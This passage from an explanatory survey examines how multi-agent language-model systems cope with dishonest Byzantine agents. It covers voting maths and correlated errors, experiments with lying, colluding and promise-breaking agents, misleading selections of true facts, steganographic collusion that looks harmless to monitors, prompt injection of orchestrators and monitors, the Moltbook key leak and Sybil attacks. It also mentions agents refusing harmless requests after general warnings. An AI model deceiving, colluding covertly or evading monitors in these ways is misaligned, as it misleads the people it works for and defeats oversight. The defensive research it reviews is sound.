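- With no Byzantine agents, at least four of seven honest agents must be right. The probability is 0.478 for all seven, 0.372 for exactly six, 0.124 for five and 0.023 for four, or about 0.997 in total.
- With two, at least four of the five honest agents must be right. The probability is 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.919.
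- With three, all four honest agents must be right. The probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

The first result is much better than any single agent could achieve. It illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states for an odd number of equally competent voters who choose independently between two options. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

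Byzantine agents do more harm than their number suggests, because each one reduces the number of honest mistakes the group can tolerate. A group of seven can still reach a correct majority after three mistakes if every agent is honest, after one if two agents are Byzantine, and only without mistakes if three are. With three Byzantine agents, the group is less reliable than one honest agent acting alone, and with four, a correct majority is impossible. Even with two, which is within the one-third limit, the vote fails to produce a correct majority about 8% of the time, although the honest agents always agree on the result of the vote.

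Now suppose the honest agents always make the same errors, perhaps because they run on the same model and read the same documents. They are then all right with probability 0.9 and all wrong with probability 0.1. With zero, two or three Byzantine agents, the seven, five or four honest agents form a majority and decide every vote, so the result is correct with probability 0.9 in all three cases.

Other cases fall between these extremes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a model in which some questions are harder than others for all agents, and a correlation ρ measures how far the agents succeed and fail together. The middle column below shows the model's results for the seven agents with ρ = 0.5.

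| Byzantine agents | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.9 |
| Two | 0.919 | 0.870 | 0.9 |
| Three | 0.656 | 0.806 | 0.9 |

Without Byzantine agents, even a correlation of 0.5 between agents' errors removes most of the benefit of voting. With three Byzantine agents, correlation helps. The group then loses its correct majority whenever a single honest agent errs, and correlated errors tend to fall in the same votes, so fewer votes are lost. This is still a poor reason to give every agent the same model, because the calculation fixes each agent's accuracy at 0.9. An attacker who finds a text that fools the shared model could mislead all the honest agents without controlling any of them.

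Adding voters doesn't solve the problem either. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *N* agents that are right as

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*,

where *p* is each agent's accuracy. Independent voters would have the same variance if there were *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) of them. At a correlation of 0.5, seven agents are worth 1.75 independent ones by this measure, and even a million are worth no more than two.

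Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing one supplier's model with another's may therefore add less diversity than Castro and Liskov's advice to use different software suggests.

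Some estimates are higher. In *Unanimously Bullish*, models from three companies predicted share prices, and the correlation was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasts probably exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues' measure is less affected by this, because it counts how often two models pick the same wrong answer when other wrong answers are available.

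## Experiments with dishonest agents in group decisions

The voting calculations fixed in advance how each agent would vote. Real agents read one another's answers before they decide, so they can correct errors with sound arguments or spread them by lying. Several research groups have put unreliable or dishonest agents into small groups of language models to see which happens. Their results differ widely, largely because the "dishonest" agents behaved very differently from one experiment to another, and in one case did not lie at all.

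### Weak models in the role of liars

Zheng and colleagues connected seven agents in six topologies and labelled between one and six of them Byzantine. The agents answered a question, read their neighbours' answers and could then revise their own. One task had ten school mathematics problems, and the other had ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers.

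The table gives the share of agents with an acceptable answer before and after the exchange, when six of the seven were Byzantine.

| Topology | Mathematics | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 63% → 69% | 23% → 46% |
| Tree | 67% → 76% | 33% → 44% |
| Random graph | 70% → 74% | 30% → 51% |
| Layered graph | 69% → 71% | 33% → 63% |
| Complete graph | 63% → 81% | 27% → 74% |
| Star, Byzantine centre | 71% → 74% | 23% → 34% |
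| Star, Byzantine leaves only | 64% → 87% | 34% → 94% |

The largest contrast is between the two stars on XSTest, where final accuracy was 34.29% (24 of 70 answers) with a Byzantine centre and 94.29% (66 of 70) with Byzantine leaves. Each group had six Byzantine agents and one honest agent, so the contrast shows how much accuracy depends on the honest agent's position. When the centre is Byzantine, the honest agent is at a leaf and only the centre hears it directly, whereas when all the leaves are Byzantine, it is at the centre and every other agent hears it.

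The paper's appendix shows that no agent lied on purpose, which is another reason why these results don't challenge the one-third limit. The honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini and the Byzantine ones on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and all had the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. The "attack strategies" in the appendix are only positions in the network, such as the root of a tree or the end of a chain.

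The researchers picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong, but the Byzantine agents still often got the mathematics right. Between 63 and 71% of all first answers were correct, so even if the honest agent was never wrong, the other six were right 57 to 67% of the time. A weak model also doesn't choose its mistakes to mislead, as a worst-case liar would, and it may accept a correction. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that weaker models can often recognise a better answer when they read one.

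### Votes weighted by confidence

Zheng and colleagues then built a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher than its own. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

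The scores can come from asking each agent how confident it is, or from training a classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. With the classifier, the share of correct agents in a complete graph rose from one in seven to all seven on both tasks. In a star with a Byzantine centre, only two of the seven ended up correct, although the group's chosen answer was right every time. Self-reported confidence worked less well. On XSTest, the share of correct agents in that star fell from 17% to 4%.

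When a group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, however many agents support it, a single expert or liar can overrule everyone else. Suppose six agents each report a confidence of 0.9 in the mill's real account number, while one reports 1.0 in a false number. The group chooses the false number because its average is higher. Reading confidence from a model's internal activity avoids relying on the agent's own report, but the mill is unlikely to give the restaurant group access to its model's internals, and a dishonest mill could supply false readings.

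### Agents with instructions to disrupt

Anand and Pappas asked fifteen honest agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and any number was acceptable. They instructed the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement, some by proposing high numbers and others by proposing low ones. All the agents ran on Llama 3.2, a small open model with three billion parameters.

With two Byzantine agents, the honest ones agreed in only one of ten trials. The researchers then added a classical filter, ordinary software that sorts the proposals and removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest before they reach an honest agent's model. With *f* set to the number of Byzantine agents, all ten trials ended in agreement. Removing far more proposals than necessary also helped. With no Byzantine agents present, removing six from each end raised agreement from six trials in ten to all ten.

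The filter kept working even when more than a third of the agents were Byzantine, but again these agents did not lie in the most damaging way possible. As Anand and Pappas point out, they pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes. An agent that proposed numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals might have got past it.

This kind of filter works only on values that software can sort. It could discard the highest and lowest price quotes for flour, but ten written reports on a supplier's reliability have no highest or lowest.

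### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt the filter to written answers. They object to self-reported confidence because a Byzantine agent can simply claim to be certain. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, the agent that receives an answer scores it and ignores any score the sender gives. Let *F* be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any agent may have. The method then works as follows:

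1. Each agent answers the question alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives, after first working through the problem itself.
4. It looks at the neighbours' answers that scored lower than its own, and discards up to *F* of the lowest.
5. Its model reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it. The agent scores the result and returns to step 2.

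The method has no leader, like the one in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), which relies on separate evaluator agents. But it needs many model calls. Seven agents that exchange answers for six rounds make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls for each question.

#### The condition on the network

If an agent has only *F* neighbours, step 4 could remove them all, so the method requires a sufficiently connected network. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbours outside that group. Lee and colleagues require the network to be (*F* + 1)-robust. Since each agent discards at most *F* neighbours, two separate groups can't both lose all contact with agents outside their own group.

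Earlier results on local filtering set a stricter condition. Anand and Pappas cite a theorem for agents that discard the highest and lowest numbers they receive. It requires the network to remain (*F* + 1)-robust after the removal of any set of up to *F* agents, which might be the Byzantine ones. The honest agents must therefore have enough links among themselves, while Lee and colleagues also count links to Byzantine agents. If every agent can talk to every other, the older condition requires 3*F* + 1 agents, the same number as the one-third limit, while Lee and colleagues' condition requires only 2*F* + 1.

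The newer condition also guarantees less. With a suitable rule for updating the numbers, the honest agents' values provably converge under the older condition. The newer one guarantees only that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer. This helps little if the agent judges answers poorly.

Lee and colleagues also write that the reliable agents stay connected to one another after filtering, but their condition doesn't ensure this. For example, a network of the purchasing, shipping and mill's agents, all linked to each other, meets the condition with *F* = 1. If the mill's agent tells a convincing lie, each of the other two may rank its own answer first, the lie second and the other's honest answer last. Each then discards the other's honest answer and hears only from the mill's agent.

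#### What the tests found

Lee and colleagues compared their method with the confidence-weighted vote. Most tests used four agents on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one dishonest agent. The test on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, used four honest agents and three dishonest ones. The table shows how often the majority of all seven agents was right, with ranges across the topologies tested.

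| Questions | Stronger model | Confidence-weighted vote | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 17–27% | 73–83% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 93% |

The new method is clearly better than the old one, but for strong agents it is not clearly better than working alone. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every HMMT question correctly before they communicated, and 93% afterwards. On the 100 mathematics problems, the stronger agents' accuracy rose by three points in one topology and fell by three or four in the other two. Weaker agents gained more, in one case improving from 25% to 38%. The method is therefore mainly useful for preventing most of the damage caused by listening to dishonest agents.

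The dishonest agent was also easy to defend against. It sent a stored answer to an unrelated question and claimed complete confidence. That claim does severe damage when confidence decides the vote, but Self-Anchored Consensus ignores it, and an answer to the wrong question is easy to reject. A plausible wrong solution would be a harder test, as would a prompt injection in the answer, since the receiving model has to read the text to score it.

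Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of dishonest behaviour, in groups of seven or nine. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. The method is meant for answers an agent can check by its own reasoning, and a purchasing agent can't work out the mill's account number that way.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) examines groups in which each agent holds only part of the evidence. Honest agents could pool their parts and recover the facts, but one deceptive agent with a key piece did substantial damage. Honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the deceiver left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group more uncertain and less likely to agree on the false answer, but not more often right.

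### Broken promises in a coordination game

An agent can also say the right thing and then do something else. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses the Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust, to study this. Each of four agents chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare always earns 3, while one that hunts the stag without everyone's help earns nothing. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance that all the others join in is above 30%.

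Before choosing, each agent broadcast one word. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending one doesn't reduce the agent's payoff or commit it to a choice. The agents played five rounds and could see everyone's messages and choices from earlier rounds.

The Byzantine player was a fixed program that always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. El Mir and colleagues point out that the group's success rate of 0% follows from the rules, since no group can succeed with such a member. Among the other agents, 98% hunted the stag in the first round, 43% in the second, once they had seen the betrayal, and 38% in the fifth. They earned an average of 1.5 points a round, half of what they would have earned by always hunting hares.

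After the first betrayal, agents built on Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly gave up hunting the stag for good and earned 2.42 points a round, while those built on Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting it and earned 0.45. The reaction doesn't seem to be fixed for every model, since GPT-4o always gave up in groups of four but did so in fewer than half of the trials with groups of five or six.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages the agents could see, with no Byzantine player present. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag.

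| Messages each agent could see | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the centre's (star; the centre saw all) | 0% | 80% |

They conclude that agents stop cooperating when they know that some messages are hidden from them, and that telling agents about the network can be a security risk. The wording of the prompts, which are in the appendix, could be a simpler explanation. Agents who were told about the limits on what they could see were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked whether cooperating was safe. The other agents' instructions didn't even give the number of players. The wording probably had its own effect, because cooperation also differed between the two groups in the first row, where nothing was hidden. Similarly, general warnings made some agents in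 the simulated chemistry laboratory refuse harmless requests.

Cooperation in the star was already low without a Byzantine agent, with agents hunting the stag in 24% of their choices. Honest agents did so in 28% of their choices when a leaf was Byzantine and 13% when the centre was. A dishonest leaf therefore did no measurable extra harm, while a dishonest centre roughly halved cooperation.

### Compromised agents with tools

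*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which compromised agents can disrupt practical work. It has a group of four specialised agents for each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The legal group, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The benchmark contains 300 attack cases, 100 harmless tasks and 211 simulated tools, some of them malicious.

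Half of the six attack types work through text, by adding a hostile instruction or a false claim of authority to the user's request, or by planting an injection in outside content. The others change the standing instructions of one or more agents:

- A Byzantine agent gives false, inconsistent or meaningless output, or sabotages the use of tools. This is narrower than the classical definition, which also covers subtle lies. Kavathekar and colleagues expect such an agent to be easier to detect than a persuasive one.
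- Colluding agents work together towards the attacker's goal.
- Contradicting agents are two agents with similar jobs that deliberately give conflicting information. The attacker can succeed just by leaving the task unfinished.

In the purchasing example, two price-checking agents that keep disputing each other's figures could make the flour order miss its deadline, even if they persuade no one.

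Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models in two frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and compared three ways of organising the agents. An orchestrator could plan and assign the work, the agents could take turns in a fixed order, or each agent could choose which one to hand the work to next. They found the systems highly vulnerable across the different attacks. They also propose an Effective Robustness Score that takes into account both safety and performance on ordinary work, because a group that refused every request would look perfectly secure if only safety were measured.

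Small differences between these designs are hard to interpret. Each attack has only ten cases per field, so one case changes the success rate in that field by ten percentage points. The designs also differ in more than topology, since an orchestrator writes a plan and keeps a record of progress, which agents working in a fixed order do not have.

### False conclusions from true statements

In every experiment so far, a perfect fact-checker could have caught the dishonest agent's false statements or broken promises. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who states only facts. Suppose a competitor of the mill chooses which reports the purchasing agent sees. The agent reads that the mill's lorries stayed in the yard on Monday, that its finance director has resigned and that another mill nearby has gone bankrupt. All three reports may be true and unrelated,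 but an agent that connects them may conclude that the mill is about to fail and move the order to the competitor.

Hu and colleagues simulated this with Twitter rumours from six real events. The attacker's agents selected and arranged accurate posts to suggest a rumour without asserting it, and fake accounts published them. A victim agent then summarised the posts for a user. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later reported his death. The victim agent concluded that he had been the first to die, although no post had said so.

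*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 1,090 such claims. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of them. The victims described the events before they saw the claim, then judged whether the posts supported it, so the question had not shaped their first reading.

The claims included unverified rumours as well as false ones, so "acceptance" here does not always mean belief in something false. Some feeds also came close to stating the claim. One feed about a gunman in Ottawa noted that reports had mentioned a religious conversion, and the claim to test was that he was a convert. The experiments therefore measure how readily models go beyond their evidence, and probably overstate how often true posts alone would make them believe a falsehood.

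The January paper also argues that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable. When the researchers asked two small models to reason step by step, their acceptance of the claims rose by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. However, results across models were mixed. GPT-4.1 accepted 66% of the claims, while its smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, accepted 86%. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 92%, while the much newer Claude 4.5 Haiku accepted 42%. Some improvements evidently make models less vulnerable, though all of these models are now old.

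Adding more agents helped little. For each claim, five copies of the same model read the same posts, and the final decision came from either a majority vote or another model acting as judge. Acceptance stayed above 50% under both methods. The judge could see the original posts, but it also read the victims' confident explanations. Hu and colleagues call these victims *implicit colluders* because they spread the attacker's conclusion while believing it. Their agreement adds little evidence, since all five drew on the same selection of posts.

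One possible defence, suggested in the January paper, is to watch for sudden jumps in an agent's belief as it reads. The later experiments make this look less promising. In artificial worlds where the researchers knew every fact, agents showed similar patterns of response to sound and misleading evidence, so a sudden jump may simply mean that an agent has read a good reason to change its mind.

The November study therefore tests a monitor that examines the support for the conclusion. A language model determines how each post relates to the claim, and logical rules then remove assumptions and check whether support remains. The monitor raises a warning if no single post directly supports the claim. With these warnings, the accuracy of four models rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The check suits simple claims, such as the number of hostages, better than conclusions that properly depend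 on several facts. For example, if one report says that a bridge is closed and another says that the flour lorry must cross it, the purchasing agent should expect a delay even though neither report mentions one.

### Hidden collusion

Attackers can also hide the coordination between agents instead of the falsehood. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that exchange a message which obeys the protocol and looks harmless to a monitor between them. Its wording carries a signal that only the two agents can read, a technique known as *steganography*. If both agents later recommend the same haulier, the purchasing agent may wrongly count their recommendations as two independent opinions.

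A filter that examines messages one at a time can't reliably detect collusion, for much the same reason that it misses a misleading selection of facts. Each message passes on its own, whether the filter tests for truth or for hostile instructions. The deception lies in who chose the messages, who controls the senders, and whether two reports rest on the same source. Encryption and signatures don't reveal this either, because colluding agents send genuine messages under their own names.

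Blocking private channels isn't enough to prevent collusion, as the price-fixing experiment showed. A group can also collude without a secret code if its members agreed on a plan before they joined. In *Lying with Truths*, all the posts were public, and the only thing hidden was that one attacker controlled the accounts.

A defender could look for agents that agree suspiciously often. In their January paper, Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the beliefs of several models that read the same material, because coordinated manipulation may produce unusually close agreement. But Kim and colleagues found that honest models also tend to make the same mistakes. If two suppliers' agents make the same odd recommendation, they may be colluding or just running on similar models.

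## What breaks when trust rests on one central component

Nobody can notice that two suppliers' agents agree suspiciously often without seeing both agents' messages. Many other checks also require a view of the whole system or power over it, so designers tend to give that view or power to one component, and other safeguards come to depend on it. Engineers call a component or key a *root of trust* when all other checks are built on the assumption that it is honest.

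Four components could play this role in the purchasing example. An orchestrator assigns the work inside the restaurant group, an identity service establishes which agent belongs to which firm, a log store records what happened, and a monitor watches the traffic for attacks. Anyone who takes over one of these gains a lot of influence at once, but an attacker can often get the same result with less effort by feeding the component false information.

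### The orchestrator

Because the orchestrator has the user's original request, it can refuse a harmful task before any work starts and compare each later step with the original aim. But an attacker who controls it can send orders that every agent below it will normally obey. Deceiving the orchestrator can do nearly as much damage. In the control-flow hijacking attacks and the theft of Social Security numbers, it was honest but acted on text that outsiders had planted. The orchestrator also learns about its agents' work only from their reports, which is why the coding agent's warnings in the Crew AI runs never reached it.

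Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested how well different designs resist a malicious user. They gave existing sets of harmful web browsing, coding and desktop computer tasks to a single agent and to groups of agents, in 13 designs altogether. The designs differed in how the agents divided the work, who could talk to whom, and how much each agent could see of the others' actions and reasoning. The table shows how often GPT-4o agents completed the harmful task in six of these designs.

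| Design | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists as peers | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

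In the browser, a system whose orchestrator handed its plan to a single executor refused 94% of the harmful tasks while planning, compared with 75% for an agent working alone. When the orchestrator split the work between specialists, for example with one agent clicking and filling in forms and another scrolling and opening pages, refusals at the planning stage fell to 40%. Each specialist received only its own instruction, and an instruction to click a button looks much the same whether or not it is part of a fraud. This group also did slightly better than the agent working alone on harmless tasks (95% against 93%), so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem.

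The four peers completed the fewest harmful browser tasks of the three four-specialist designs, possibly because each peer could see the whole request. They also finished only 81% of the harmless tasks, while the orchestrator's group finished 98%. On code and desktop tasks, the orchestrator's group was the safest of the three and the chain was the least safe. Some of these gaps are small. On the desktop, the orchestrator's group completed four harmful tasks and the peers completed six.

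Hagag and colleagues attribute much of the damage to specialists that lack the full context, but their own memory tests cast some doubt on this. When they gave all the agents in the orchestrator's group the full history of actions and reasoning, completed harm rose from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% for code.

The choice of model mattered more than the design. In every design, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and at most two of the 160 code tasks. On the desktop, it still completed slightly more harmful tasks with an orchestrator and one executor (seven) than alone (five).

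In all these tests, the attacker was a user with a harmful request, and every agent was honest. The tests measure how well an orchestrator filters requests, and a hostile orchestrator may have quite different effects. El Mir and colleagues' coordination game comes closer to testing a hostile orchestrator. In that game, a dishonest agent at the centre of a star network roughly halved cooperation.

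### Leaders that can stall a decision

A group of equal agents still depends on a central component if one member has to propose each decision. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* examines two earlier systems that work this way. In BlockAgents, the first evaluator to publish a valid record of its assessments becomes the leader, and the others debate its proposal for several rounds. If the proposal doesn't win a majority, the process starts again with a new leader. Trusted MultiLLMN changes its leader every round and requires two-thirds of the votes, weighted by reputation.

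A dishonest leader can stall either system by proposing something the others will reject. If each leader in BlockAgents has three rounds, two dishonest leaders in a row waste six rounds. Faulty primaries can delay PBFT in a similar way, but rounds in these systems are slow because language models must read and judge text. Even an honest leader can lower the quality of the result. The group votes on one proposal at a time, so a mediocre answer can pass even when another member has a better one.

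The paper's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question independently. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as invented facts and faulty logic, and send their scores to one another. Each evaluator combines the scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' score lists. The answer with the highest combined score wins. The honest evaluators all use the same lists, so they pick the same answer.

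A few extreme scores affect a geometric median much less than an average. In one example, a dishonest evaluator gave the best answer zero out of 100. The geometric median was still 88.2, whereas the average would have been 78.9.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a simple majority vote. The rival systems were not actually run. Their scores assume that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote, so real leaders would probably have done better.

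The speed comparison also simulated a worst case, in which one dishonest leader followed another. The leader-based systems took longer with each additional dishonest agent, while DecentLLMs always took about 221 seconds. Nearly four minutes per question might be acceptable for choosing a supplier but not for negotiating a price.

The researchers also added dishonest evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. DecentLLMs chose an honest worker's answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the dishonest worker's answer, although most evaluators were still honest. This result contradicts the paper's suggestion elsewhere that an honest majority is enough.

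The dishonest workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, so their answers were easy to mark down. But in the same example, the evaluators gave a wrong answer from an honest worker 83.0 and a correct one only 55.6. Removing the leader prevents one agent from blocking the decision, but it does not correct errors that most evaluators share.

### Identity services and registries

An identity service protects against impersonation by linking each credential to a known party. An attacker who takes over the service can issue credentials in anyone's name, and every later check will accept them. An attacker might also obtain a credential by fraud, for instance by posing as a mill employee who has lost a key and needs a new one. Even a service that issues every credential correctly does not monitor what agents do with them.

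A registry, which helps agents find one another, is a separate source of risk. The A2A Project describes it as an intermediary that stores many firms' agent cards and answers queries, such as which agents offer a certain skill. The protocol does not cover how firms register, so each registry sets its own conditions. A hostile registry could leave the mill out of its results. The signatures on the remaining cards would still be valid, and the purchasing agent would have no sign that the mill was missing.

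In *BlockA2A*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that A2A and similar frameworks rely too heavily on central components. They say that central authentication creates single points of failure, that central logs can be tampered with or have gaps, and that permissions change too slowly to stop an agent that has turned hostile. They also propose a blockchain-based replacement, which gives them a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of existing frameworks. They wrote before version 1.0 of A2A was final.

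Their objection to central authentication is only partly right. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets each server choose its own login methods and requires it to authenticate every request. Clients should check the server's TLS certificate against certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for which key belongs to which domain. Clients usually trust many of these, and any one of them could wrongly vouch for a false mill. A2A therefore has many places where an impostor might get in, but no single authority that every agent depends on.

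Firms can create such an authority themselves by sharing a login provider, such as Google's login service, which one example in the specification uses. If the mill, the haulier and the payments company all did this, an attacker who controlled the provider could pose as any of their customers, and an outage would lock every customer out. If each used its own provider, the restaurant group would need separate credentials for each supplier, because A2A leaves clients to obtain credentials outside the protocol. Zou and colleagues are right that this makes it harder to establish identity across firms.

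### The log store

After an attack, the restaurant group needs a log to work out which message led to which payment and which notes it should delete. An attacker who can edit the log can remove this evidence or plant false evidence against an honest agent. Even a complete, unaltered log can mislead. In the freight-charge attack, it would contain a delivery report from the real haulier followed by an authorised payment. The web page that started the attack would appear only in the haulier's own records, if at all.

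A2A has no central log, so the objection to central logs does not fit it well. Under the specification, agents should log security events such as failed logins and keep audit trails for sensitive operations, but the specification sets no common format and no protection against tampering. The four firms in the purchasing example would keep four separate logs, probably with different contents. The gaps and inconsistencies that Zou and colleagues describe are real, but in A2A they come from too little central record-keeping.

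The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends distributed tracing, in which each system passes on a shared identifier so that investigators can join the logs later. This helps if all the firms involved are honest, but any of them can rewrite its own log. HTTPS encryption protects a message only while it travels. If a mill's log shows a restaurant group ordering 400 kilograms and the group's own log shows 40, neither log proves to a court which order the group sent. Zou and colleagues are right that A2A's standard protections do not settle such disputes.

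### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. One central database held the agents' login keys, private messages and public posts, so Moltbook relied on it both to identify agents and to record what they had written. On 31 January 2026 the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read and change this database without logging in. The cause was a missing access rule.

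Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* confirms that the database leak exposed keys for 1.5 million agents, with which "an attacker could fully impersonate any agent on the platform". The keys were genuine, so a login with a stolen one would have looked like any other. Wiz does not report that anyone used the keys this way.

It did test whether outsiders could change Moltbook's content, and rewrote an existing post even after the site had blocked access to its most sensitive data. An attacker could have planted prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents read. The posts and votes are poor evidence of what the agents did, because anyone could have edited them while the database was open. The damage could also have spread beyond Moltbook, because some agents had shared keys for outside services, such as OpenAI's, in private messages.

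### Monitoring and revocation

The case for a central monitor is strongest when harm depends on several steps that each look innocent. In the freight-charge attack, a monitor that received the web page, the haulier's report and the payment request could detect that the account number came from a stranger. None of the agents had all three. Yang and colleagues note that an observer with a wide view may trace more of an attack than a local one, but also requires more trust and gathers sensitive information in one place.

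An attacker who controls such a monitor can suppress its alarms. If the monitor can also block agents, the attacker could flag the honest ones and halt the restaurant group's orders. A monitor built on a language model has to read the attacker's text, so a prompt injection may deceive it too. Hidden signals between colluding agents may look harmless to it. The restaurant group's monitor would normally have no access to messages between the mill and the haulier. A warning that comes after the payment has gone through may be too late to recover the money.

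A central issuer can also cut off a compromised agent quickly. If every firm checks the purchasing agent's credential with the issuer before acting on a request, the issuer can stop the agent everywhere by cancelling that credential once. Without a common issuer, somebody has to inform each firm and rely on all of them to act.

Moltbook's repair shows the same advantage. The first fix came an hour and 41 minutes after Wiz made contact, and the last one about an hour and a half later. Because all the agents used one database, these fixes protected all of them without their owners having to do anything. However, closing the database would not have disabled keys that somebody had already copied.

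Zou and colleagues' complaint about slow revocation largely holds. A2A requires servers to check authorisation on every operation, so a server can refuse a blocked agent's next request. But the specification only recommends that agents have a way to revoke credentials, and it sets no time limit and, as with approvals, no standard method.

The delay often arises because servers check tokens with the central issuer too rarely. Many access tokens are valid until they expire, and a server that doesn't check with the issuer may accept one that has been cancelled. If tokens last an hour, a compromised agent could keep its access for up to an hour. Checking every request with the issuer would remove most of this delay, but no order could then go through while the issuer was offline.

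### Counting agents without an authority

Votes and Byzantine limits only work if each participant is a separate party. Six honest agents can tolerate two Byzantine ones under the one-third limit. An attacker who joins the six under three names breaks that guarantee, and one who joins under seven names wins every majority vote. DecentLLMs also depends on this assumption because it needs most of its evaluators to be honest, and it is designed with open blockchain platforms in mind.

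Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a network cannot reliably show that they are separate parties unless a central authority vouches for them. A cryptographic signature can show that a message comes from the same key holder as before, but it cannot show that two keys belong to different parties, because one party can create any number of keys.

Without an authority, an agent can test newcomers itself by giving each one a task that uses up most of a participant's resources, such as a hard computational puzzle with a short deadline. Alternatively, it can accept a newcomer once enough identities that it already accepts have vouched for it. Douceur proved that an attacker can defeat these methods in several ways:

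- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for a bakery with one server, someone who rents 50 such servers can pose as 50 bakeries.
- Unless the agent tests all newcomers at the same moment, even one server is enough for any number of identities, because the attacker can reuse it for each new name.
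- If five vouchers are enough, five colluding parties can vouch for as many false identities as they like. A single party with the resources of six ordinary participants can do the same, since it can first pass the test under five names.
- Honest participants also have to coordinate their tests with one another. Suppose there are 30 of them and five vouchers are enough. An attacker with the resources of one participant can present a different name to each group of five in turn and end up with six identities.

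Redundancy is therefore safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer must be vouched for by more participants than are faulty. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They look no easier to meet in an open market of agents, where one company may have thousands of times the computing power of another.

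The argument applies to strangers, but the restaurant group, the mill, the haulier and the payments company have contracts with one another, so they can establish that they are separate firms without any puzzles. The authority also need not be a single machine. Douceur requires only that it be "logically" central, so several servers could share the work and check one another. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. For example, a system that distinguishes its members by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

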